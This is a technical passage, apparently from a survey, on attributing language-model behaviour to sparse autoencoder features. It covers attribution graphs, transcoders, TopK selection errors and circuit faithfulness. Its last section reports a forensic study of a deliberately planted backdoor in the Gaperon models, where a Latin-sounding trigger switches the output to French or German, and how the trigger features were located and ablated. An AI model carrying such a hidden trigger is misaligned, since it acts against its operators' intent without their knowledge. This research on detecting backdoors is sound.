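The developers suggest applying the method to sparse features next. It would need some changes, because zeroing an inactive feature is already known to have no effect, so shifting that estimate would only add an error. A feature that fires on one prompt in a thousand would also provide very few past errors to learn from.

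The table compares the options for one prompt and a zero baseline. Pass counts exclude the one forward and one backward pass for the plain score, unless the method replaces that score. $L$ is the number of layers.

| Method | Passes | What it corrects | Tested on SAE features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution score | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing | Yes, in several models |
| Ablating the top $k$ features | $k$ forward | False positives, and the sizes of the top $k$ effects | Yes, and exact by definition |
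| Random groups | $M$ forward | Nothing, but limits the size of a missed effect | No |
| AtP\* softmax repair | Less than 2 forward, for all queries and keys | Saturation in the first softmax after the edit | No |
| GradDrop | About $(L+1)/2$ backward | Cancelling direct and indirect effects | No |
| IG with $N$ steps, features moved together | $N$ forward and $N$ backward per SAE, replacing the plain score | Saturation and other curvature, but mixes in interactions | Yes, in Pythia-70M |
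| HVP correction | 1 backward per feature, or 1 for all features with interactions mixed in | Moderate curvature | Yes, in GPT-2 Small |
| HVP with $K$ steps | $K$ forward and $2K$ backward per component | Saturation and other curvature | No |
| RelP | 1 forward, 1 backward, replacing the plain score | Normalisation and flat activation functions, but ignores changes in attention | Yes, in Pythia-70M, as sets of features |
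| GIM | 1 forward, 1 backward, replacing the plain score | Redundancy between attention scores | No |
| Guided-AP on one prompt | 256 forward per layer in the main tests | Errors that many components share | No |

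## What changes when the downstream quantity is another sparse feature?

The downstream quantity can be the activation of a feature in a later layer instead of an output such as a logit difference. The scores then estimate how much each earlier feature contributed to the later one, so a researcher can trace a behaviour back through the model feature by feature. These scores are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on a prompt. But a feature is harder to use as a target than a logit difference, because many SAEs switch their features on and off abruptly.

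### The weight of an edge

Take feature $i$ at one layer and feature $j$ at a later layer. The later SAE's encoder gives feature $j$ a score of $\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}$ plus a constant, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the later activation vector and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the row of encoder weights for feature $j$. Raising $f_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves the earlier activation vector by $\delta\mathbf{v}_i$. The layers in between turn this into a movement of about $\delta J\mathbf{v}_i$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the later vector with respect to the earlier one. The encoder score of feature $j$ therefore changes by $\delta\,\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}J\mathbf{v}_i$. Multiplying this rate by the upstream activation gives the edge weight:

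$$\text{edge}_{i\to j} = f_i\;\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}J\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

This is the same attribution score, with the encoder score of feature $j$ as the metric. It estimates how much the encoder score falls when we zero feature $i$.

Suppose each unit of an upstream feature's activation changes the later activation vector by $J\mathbf{v}_i = (0.1, 0.2, -0.05)$, and the upstream feature's activation is 2. A later feature with the encoder row $(0, 1, 0)$ increases by 0.2 per unit, so the edge weight is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

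We can compute the edges without forming the whole matrix $J$. A backward pass from feature $j$ gives $\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}J$, and its dot products with the decoder directions give every edge into $j$. A Jacobian-vector product pushes the direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ forward through the layers to get $J\mathbf{v}_i$, which gives every edge out of $i$. Either way, a full graph takes one pass per feature, whereas scoring every feature against one output took a single backward pass.

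The edge formula uses the gradient of the downstream feature's encoder score, before the selection rule is applied. When a ReLU feature is on, its activation equals its score, so the two have the same derivative, but when it is off, the derivative of its activation is zero. The "singular noun" feature from the earlier table is 0 on "The teachers" and 2 on "The teacher". It can have a large attribution score with a patched baseline, but using the gradient of its activation on "The teachers" would give every edge into it an attribution of zero.

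### Subtracting the paths through other features

Marks and colleagues score an edge by its effect on the final metric. They multiply three numbers: the change in the upstream feature, the derivative of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream feature, and the derivative of the metric with respect to the downstream feature.

That is enough for an edge between the residual stream and the attention or MLP output next to it. For two residual-stream features in consecutive layers, the derivative also includes the paths through the attention and MLP features between them, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting these paths twice, Marks and colleagues subtract them:

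$$\text{edge effect} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial d}{\partial k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u)$$

Here $u$ is the upstream activation, $u'$ is its patched value, $d$ is the downstream activation, and $k$ runs over everything in between.

Suppose raising $u$ by one unit raises $d$ by 5 in total. The same change raises an MLP feature by 2, and each unit of that feature raises $d$ by 1.5, so 3 of the 5 units come through the MLP feature and the other 2 through the direct edge. If patching lowers $u$ by 3 and the metric rises by 0.4 per unit of $d$, the direct edge has an effect of 0.4 × 2 × (−3) = −2.4. The path through the MLP feature adds −3.6, for a total of −6.

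The SAE errors are nodes in this graph too, and each is a whole vector. In Pythia-70M an error has 512 entries, so differentiating each entry separately would take 512 backward passes. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream it would take thousands. But the formula only needs the error's derivative after multiplication by a known vector $\mathbf{a}$, the gradient of the metric with respect to the error. As with the Hessian-vector product, the software can treat this vector as a constant, multiply first and differentiate afterwards:

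$$\mathbf{a}^{\top}\frac{\partial\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial(\mathbf{a}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon})}{\partial u}$$

The quantity on the right is the derivative of a single number, so one backward pass computes it for every upstream feature. Computing $\mathbf{a}$ takes one forward pass, for a total of two passes.

### Replacing the MLPs

These edges are still first-order estimates, because the Jacobian changes when the features do. Much of that change comes from the nonlinear activation functions in the MLP layers. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation as well as represent its output.

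Ge and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed. An attention layer with fixed weights only multiplies vectors by constant matrices and adds the results. Nothing nonlinear then remains between one feature and the next, so a feature's score is exactly linear in the features that feed into it directly.

Effects that pass through an intermediate feature are not exactly linear, because that feature has a ReLU. Suppose feature A contributes 2 to the score of feature B and everything else contributes −1, so B's activation is 1. Zeroing A lowers B's score by 2, as the edge predicts, but B's activation falls only from 1 to 0. If B excites a third feature C, following the edges from A to B to C overestimates the effect on C by a factor of two.

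Ge and colleagues used their edges to study a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. On the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of the studied feature's activation at "1" and 314% at "3". A share above 100% means the other contributions sum to a negative number. At "3", where one of the two brackets has already closed, a closing-bracket feature lowers the activation. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution came through a single attention head.

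When two features connect only through the residual stream, the weight per unit of activation is the dot product of the later feature's encoder row and the earlier feature's decoder direction. This weight is the same on every prompt. However, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the largest weights connect features that never fire together. These weights probably have no effect on ordinary text, which is a reason not to read all the weights as a general wiring diagram of the model.

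### Attribution graphs for a larger model

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied a similar method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. The edge weight becomes a sum over the layers that feature $i$ writes to before feature $j$ reads:

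$$\text{edge}_{i\to j} = f_i\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}J^{\text{frozen}}_{\ell}\,\mathbf{v}_{i,\ell}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_{i,\ell}$ is what feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$. To compute the frozen Jacobian, Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass through the original model with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors. The gradient can then travel only along the residual stream and through the attention heads' copying. It can't pass through an MLP, so the edges are direct effects, with no intermediate paths to subtract.

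The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the transcoders' errors. Apart from constants, each feature's score equals the sum of the edges into it.

These edges describe a local replacement model, which consists of the transcoders, the frozen attention weights and scaling factors, and corrections for the transcoders' errors on one prompt. On that prompt, all its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any transcoder, even an untrained one, would produce this match, because the corrections add back whatever the transcoder misses. The corrections are specific to the prompt, so the match doesn't carry over to any other input, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

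Without the corrections and the freezing, the research model's largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. (The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.)

Error nodes also limit what a graph can explain, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of to errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training these transcoders, reports a score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For one unusual prompt, a disguised request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found that nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, and they couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

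### What frozen attention leaves out

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a language model will probably predict "Sally". It does this with an attention head that attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for such a prompt shows the information the head copied, as "Sally" features that raise the logit of "Sally", but not why the head attended to that word. As with RelP, a feature that works only by redirecting attention gets no attribution for that effect.

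Ge and colleagues handle this with a second calculation, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The split is exact because the score is a dot product. In a text that repeats "WebM", they traced the copying of "M" to a "Web" feature at the current position, paired with a feature at the earlier "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". But the number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. The contributions also describe only the raw attention score, before the softmax turns it into a weight.

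The graphs also leave out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Haiku that known names switch off. The model answers a question about a famous person partly because those features are inactive, but the graph can't show this unless the researcher already knows which inactive features to add.

### Do the edges hold in the original model?

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on downstream features. They compared these effects with an influence score that sums the contributions of all paths between two features. If feature A supplies half of B's total input and B supplies 40% of C's, ignoring signs, then this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to A's influence on C. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. That is high enough for influence to be useful in choosing experiments,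 but the comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts the direction of an effect.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbations in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the two changes were equally large, a cosine of 0.8 would give an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so most of the disagreement one layer later seems to be in direction. Several layers later, the agreement was much worse, especially in size. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause.

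These tests were also fairly lenient because the researchers froze attention in the original model too. They say this leaves direct edges "nearly forced to be confirmed", since the experiment repeats the same linear calculation. The informative check is whether the indirect effects through other features are predicted correctly. The tests don't measure ordinary ablation effects, in which attention can change in response.

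The individual case studies were more encouraging. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

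*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a related test in an image-generating model, ablating single features in the original model and comparing the effects on 86 later features with the graph's predictions. It reports accuracy comparable to Anthropic's, but the 86 targets came from its own case studies, so they are not a random sample. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) discusses using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer the model, though Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts as preliminary.

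### When a feature jumps

In November 2026, Li examined a problem with TopK SAEs that is unrelated to attention or MLPs. If an upstream edit lifts a feature's score past the cutoff (the $k$-th largest score), the feature's activation jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. No derivative can predict this jump, because the activation stays at zero until the score reaches the cutoff.

This invented example has three later features and $k = 2$. For simplicity, each feature's encoder row and decoder direction are the same coordinate axis, and the layer between is exactly linear. The upstream feature from the start of this section has an activation of 2 and $J\mathbf{v}_i = (0.1, 0.2, -0.05)$. Zeroing it changes the three scores by −0.2, −0.4 and +0.1.

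| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Standard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The standard attribution graph adds the predicted changes to the features that were already on. This gives the correct change for A but doesn't account for C overtaking B. The true change in activations is $(-0.2, -1.0, +1.0)$, and the predicted change is $(-0.2, -0.4, 0)$. Li measures error as the length of the difference between these two vectors divided by the length of the true change, which here is 1.17 / 1.43 = 0.82. Predicting no change would score 1.

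With a ReLU SAE, all three features would be on before and after the edit because all the scores are positive, so the standard prediction would be exactly right.

Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where its selection changes. The margin graph uses the same derivatives as the standard graph, but it adds the predicted changes to *every* score, including those of features that are off, and then applies the TopK rule again. In the example, it predicts scores of 1.8, 0.6 and 1.0, keeps A and C, and gets all three activations right. Li proves that the predicted activations are always correct when the layers in between are linear along the edit.

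### How often selections change

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs and one ReLU pair, with the SAEs in each pair at consecutive layers. For each pair, Li zeroed every active feature, one at a time, at 512 token positions. The errors below are medians.

| Model and layers | Selection changed | Share of squared activation change from features turning on or off | Standard graph's error | Margin graph's error |
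|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4, ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Selections change this often because there are thousands of inactive features, and some always have scores just below the cutoff. Even reducing a feature's activation by a tenth changed the next layer's selection in 19–25% of cases on the TopK pairs. When a feature turned on or off, its activation typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

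ReLU features also turn on and off in 69% of cases, but this hardly matters because their activations change continuously at zero. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the ReLU and TopK SAEs came from different libraries and had different training budgets and context lengths. But the mathematics predicts the same contrast, so the selection rule is very likely the main cause.

JumpReLU features, which Ameisen and colleagues used, also jump at their thresholds. The margin graph extends to them easily, but Li did not measure any JumpReLU pairs, so it is unclear how often these jumps occur or how much they distort Anthropic's graphs.

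Correcting for curvature doesn't help much unless the correction also updates the selection. On the first pair in the table, recomputing the attention softmax lowered the standard graph's error only from 0.739 to 0.731, while updating the selection as well lowered it to 0.072. Integrated gradients did better still. Li averaged the derivatives of the encoder scores at five points along each edit and then selected again, which gave an error of about 0.00003, averaged over three sizes of edit. The margin graph's error, averaged the same way, was 0.033. Averaging derivatives of the activations couldn't match this accuracy with any number of points, because the proof that integrated gradients are exact for one feature assumes there are no jumps.

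The margin graph becomes less accurate as the edit gets larger. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at a position on the first pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the standard graph's 0.631.

Small margins also make graphs hard to compare between SAEs. Li trained several SAEs from different random starting weights and rewrote one's features as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph, measured by squared edge weight, but only 47% when Li kept just the features active in the second SAE. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Two graphs can therefore look different mainly because slightly different features passed the cutoff.

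### Is it faster than rerunning the model?

For this task, the margin graph usually doesn't save time over rerunning the layer for each edit. On an A100 graphics processor, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds to predict 48 edits at one position, while rerunning took 2.9 milliseconds and gave exact answers. The standard graph took 10.2 milliseconds, so nearly all the time went into computing derivatives rather than repeating the selection. Rerunning was still faster at 768 edits, the largest number Li timed. On an Apple M4 laptop chip, the margin graph first became faster at 192 edits, which is 12 for each of the 16 active features.

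This comparison covers a single layer of a very small model, so its result may not hold for a graph that spans a large model. But for anyone who wants only the next layer's activations in a model like Pythia-70M, recomputing them is the better choice.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li tested whether more accurate predictions of feature activations also give more accurate predictions of the model's output. The test used the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and subject-verb agreement prompts such as "The teachers near the cabinet". Li scaled down or zeroed one layer-3 feature at a time, patched the predicted layer-4 activations into the model, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the edit actually caused. The table gives the average errors over the 4,893 edits whose true effect was at least 0.034 logits.

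| What Li patched in at layer 4 | Average error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's activations | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's activations plus randomly chosen features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's activations | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was nearly twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. But patching in the *exact* feature activations did almost as badly, so the margin graph's predictions can't be the main problem. All these patches left the layer-4 SAE error at its value from before the edit. Holding the SAE error fixed is correct at the SAE where the experimenter makes the edit, but the edit changes the error at later SAEs.

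The three-feature example shows how this goes wrong. Before the edit, the later activation vector is (2.0, 1.0, 0.9). The SAE keeps A and B, so its error is (0, 0, 0.9). The edit changes the vector to (1.8, 0.6, 1.0). The margin graph's activations are exactly right, at (1.8, 0, 1.0), but adding the old error gives (1.8, 0, 1.9), which counts feature C almost twice and omits feature B's remaining 0.6. The standard graph's activations are wrong, at (1.8, 0.6, 0), but adding the old error gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.9), which is close to the true vector.

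If the metric is the third coordinate minus the second, its true change is +0.5. The standard graph predicts +0.4, and the margin graph predicts +2.0.

When a feature enters the selection, the model's activation may have hardly changed. Much of what the feature now represents was already in the SAE error. In the public TopK pairs, the change contributed by the entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activation, and a change in the SAE error cancelled the excess.

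The same problem affects predictions that pass through a chain of features. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by converting the predicted features at the middle layer back into an activation vector. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, about as bad as predicting no change. Passing the derivative straight through both layers, without converting the middle one to features, gave an error of 0.053. Attribution graphs built from transcoders also hold their errors fixed, which may partly explain why Anthropic's predictions got worse further downstream.

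## Do the highest-scoring features together account for the behaviour?

An accurate score gives the effect of removing one feature while all the others stay in place, but researchers usually want a set of features, either to explain a behaviour or to stop it. Choosing the features with the highest scores can produce a poor set even if every score is accurate, because a feature's effect depends on which other features are present.

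### How two effects combine

Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the ablation effects of two features, and let $E_{12}$ be the effect of removing both. Then

$$E_{12} = E_1 + E_2 + I_{12}$$

where the interaction $I_{12}$ is whatever the two single effects leave out. If either feature is enough to raise the metric by 1, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is −1, so the interaction is −1. If the model needs both features, each single effect is −1 and so is the joint effect, so the interaction is +1. (These are the minimum and the product from the discussion of integrated gradients.)

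For a smooth metric and a baseline of zero, the interaction is exactly

$$I_{12} = \int_0^{f_1}\!\!\int_0^{f_2} \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,db\,da$$

The integrand measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes, which a single gradient doesn't capture. Measuring interactions directly is slow because 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and a group of three can have an interaction that doesn't appear in any of its pairs.

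Here is an invented example with five features, each with an activation of 1:

$$m = 3\min(1, A + B) + 4\,C D + 2E = 9$$

A and B are redundant, C and D work only together, and E acts alone. Their attribution scores are 0, 0, 4, 4 and 2, which exactly match the effects of ablating each feature alone. The table compares the top-scoring features with the best set of the same size, first when we keep only those features and then when we remove them.

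| Set size | Metric, keeping the top scorers | Best possible | Fall, removing the top scorers | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: 0 | A: 3 | C: 4 | C: 4 |
| 2 | C, D: 4 | A, E: 5 | C, D: 4 | C, E: 6 |
| 3 | C, D, E: 6 | A, C, D: 7 | C, D, E: 6 | A, B, C: 7 |

Keeping C without D doesn't help, and removing D after C has no further effect. The best three features to keep also differ from the best three to remove.

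Recomputing the scores after each removal helps a little. After C is removed, D's score drops to zero and E is removed next, which gives the best pair. But A and B still score zero, so the search stops at a fall of 6. Adding features one at a time to an empty set has the opposite weakness. This search adds A and E, then stops at 5 because neither C nor D helps on its own.

Adding up the effects of single features can also give the wrong answer in a real model. When Guo and colleagues removed ten features together on the prompt about Italy's language, the predicted effects added up to a rise in the metric, but the metric fell.

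### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues test a set of features, which they call a circuit, by ablating everything else. Let $m(C)$ be the average metric when only the circuit $C$ is intact and every other component has its mean value. $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues apply the same formula to what is left when they ablate the circuit:

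$$\text{faithfulness}(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The ideal value here is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit can do the task. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.

In the invented example, using zero instead of the means, the circuit {A, C, D} has a faithfulness of 7/9, or 0.78. The remaining features, B and E, score 5/9, or 0.56, because B compensates for the loss of A. The top-scoring circuit, {C, D, E}, is less faithful, at 0.67, but more complete, because the remaining features, A and B, score only 0.33.

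Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If a sixth feature lowered the metric by 3, the full model would score 6, and a circuit without that feature would score 9, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

### Small circuits for subject-verb agreement

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits for four kinds of agreement in Pythia-70M. They scored every feature and SAE error with ten-step IG and kept those above a threshold, which they varied to get circuits of different sizes. On held-out sentences, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

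These counts favour the feature circuits, because an SAE error counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested the circuits without their error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The features alone therefore didn't account for the behaviour, although ablating a few of them broke it even with every SAE error in place.

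The test also starts at layer 2 of a six-layer model, because early components tend to respond to particular words and the held-out sentences contain different words.

For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to inspect by hand. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the relative clause, and others promote the matching verb form. This mechanism is plausible, but the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depends on components that were left out.

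### Letting a person choose from the shortlist

Marks and colleagues also used the scores to make a first selection of features in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to predict a person's profession from a short biography. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did.

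Scoring the features for their effect on the classifier's predictions gave a circuit of 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. They then set all 55 to zero. The table gives percentage accuracies on a balanced test set of male and female professors and nurses. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

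| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without 55 neurons chosen the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

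The fourth row is the most useful for judging scores. Its method ranks the same 67 features using balanced, labelled data that SHIFT never had, and Marks and colleagues intended it as an upper bound. It matched SHIFT on average but scored 13 points lower on its worst group. Both methods remove 55 of the 67 features, so they share at least 43 of those removals, and the 13-point gap comes from exchanging at most 12 features.

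SHIFT worked well here, but the test used one small classifier with an obvious bias. It also involved reading 67 features by hand, which would be unmanageable for the thousands of features active on a long prompt.

### Learning which features to keep

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking so that its top features work well together. Each component gets a score, initially zero, and every training step has four parts:

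1. Pick a pair of prompts and a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. The weight is $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $s_i$ is the component's score, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from before, and $c_k$ is the same constant for every component.
3. Run the model with each component set to a blend of its own value and its value from the second prompt. A weight of 1 keeps its own value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
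4. Backpropagate to the scores and adjust them so that the blended model favours the original answer more strongly.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Every weight rises with $k$, so the larger sets contain the smaller ones.

With ordinary gradient descent, this method's first step gives scores proportional, on average, to a version of joint integrated gradients (IG) that puts extra weight on the middle of the path and subtracts the mean over all components. Later steps differ because the components currently ranked high keep most of their own values while the others don't, so each component's gradient depends on what the high-ranked ones already contribute.

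Arora and colleagues compared the rankings on SAE features of the MLP outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each feature separately at each token position. They used four agreement and four arithmetic tasks. Their main measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components in the circuit, from 0.1% to 100%. They computed faithfulness with patched values instead of means.

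| Task | Gradient times change in activation | IG | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple | 1.19 | 1.27 | 4.34 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 1.47 | 1.47 | 8.29 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 1.56 | 1.56 | 7.89 |
| Agreement within a relative clause | 1.46 | 1.49 | 6.35 |
| Addition | 0.71 | 0.90 | 4.02 |
| Months | 0.82 | 0.89 | 4.90 |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.95 | 6.84 |
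| Hours | 0.81 | 1.04 | 4.02 |

A random ranking scores about 0.26. The learned ranking's CPR is 3 to 7 times IG's. This gain comes from the training, because an untrained version scored 0.85–1.59, similar to IG.

A circuit that reproduced the full model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A value of 8.29 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuit favours the right answer about eight times as strongly as the full model does. Training rewards a larger logit difference without limit, so it discards features that favour the wrong answer. The resulting circuit is useful for finding features that push towards an answer, but it isn't a good description of what the full model does.

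CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the components make up less than 1% of the range of sizes, while those with more than half of the components make up half of it. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the right answer still has the higher logit. It is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count much more.

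The learned ranking loses most of its advantage on this measure. For MLP neurons, IG scored 0.49–0.69 on the eight tasks and the default learned ranking scored 0.46–0.65, without beating IG on any of them. The plain gradient did worse, at 0.27–0.63. When training sampled small values of $k$ more often, the learned ranking beat IG on six tasks, tied on one and lost on one, but its CPR was lower. For every kind of component tested, including SAE features, the learned ranking was ahead of IG on compactness or close behind.

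A test on attention heads and MLP blocks provides evidence on whether exact single effects are enough for choosing a set. On the validation data, average compactness was 0.41 when components were ranked by patching each one separately, 0.47 with ten-step IG, and 0.48 with the learned ranking. Much of the gap between exact patching and IG comes from one task, choosing between two names in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching scored 0.07 and IG scored 0.49. Joint IG's scores include interactions, which may help when choosing a set. No equivalent comparison exists for SAE features.

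### One set for a task, or one for each prompt?

A single ranking for a task is useful only if the same features matter on most of its prompts. Li and Subramani checked this on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of features with the highest IG-based scores, among those whose activation differed between the original prompt and its altered version. The task's circuit contained the features that appeared in at least half of its prompt circuits.

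On average, only 17.3% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. This overlap was 41% for addition but 2–5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. Neurons had a lower average overlap, 9.4%, while attention heads and MLP blocks had 91–100% overlap on every task.

Heads and blocks are consistent partly because the same ones turn up for every task. To measure this, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit. The difference was 28.3% of the task's baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons, and about zero for heads and blocks. Feature and neuron circuits were therefore similarly specific to their tasks, but the feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

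On the names task, removing all 256 shared features left the accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This seems likely, but each prompt's top 10% contains roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, and removing that many might do a lot of damage regardless of what they represent.

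### Contributing to an answer without controlling it

Editing the right feature on the right prompt may not change what the model writes, even if the feature's attribution score is exact. Suppose a French word's logit is 8 higher than an English word's, and one feature supplies 2 of that difference. Its attribution score is 2, which could easily be the highest of any feature. Removing the feature leaves a lead of 6, so the model still writes the French word. Likewise, adding the feature on a prompt where the English word leads by 8 only reduces that lead to 6.

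In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report a case that may work this way. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. A fixed sequence of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. Antoun and colleagues first looked for SAE features that fire on the trigger but not on ordinary text. They then removed these features from triggered prompts and added single features to prompts without a trigger.

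In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found three such features for French. These features had attribution scores among the 20 largest on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The table compares them with the most successful features from layer 15, the best result from a sweep of 12 SAEs.

| French continuations | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, features intact | 82% | 71% |
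| Trigger present, features removed | 3% | 77% |
| No trigger, one feature added | 89% | At most 3% |

Antoun and colleagues interpret the layer-31 features as signs that the model has already switched languages. Earlier layers detect the trigger and make the switch, and by the last layer the activations look much like those of any French text.

This result illustrates the difference between contribution and control, but the way the features were scored may partly explain it. The metric was the sum of up to 20 French tokens' logits minus the sum for six common English words. With 20 French tokens, a feature that raised every logit by 1 would raise this metric by about 14 without changing any probability. The metric also covers only the next token, while the interventions were judged on continuations of up to 64 tokens. Finally, Antoun and colleagues intervened on only three features, chosen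 because they detect the trigger, so at least 17 of the 20 top-scoring features on each prompt stayed in place and could have kept the output French.

Removing features can stop a behaviour even when adding one of them does not start it. When the best layer-15 features for German were removed, German continuations fell from 92% to zero, but adding one of those features to an ordinary prompt never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect the addition failed because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

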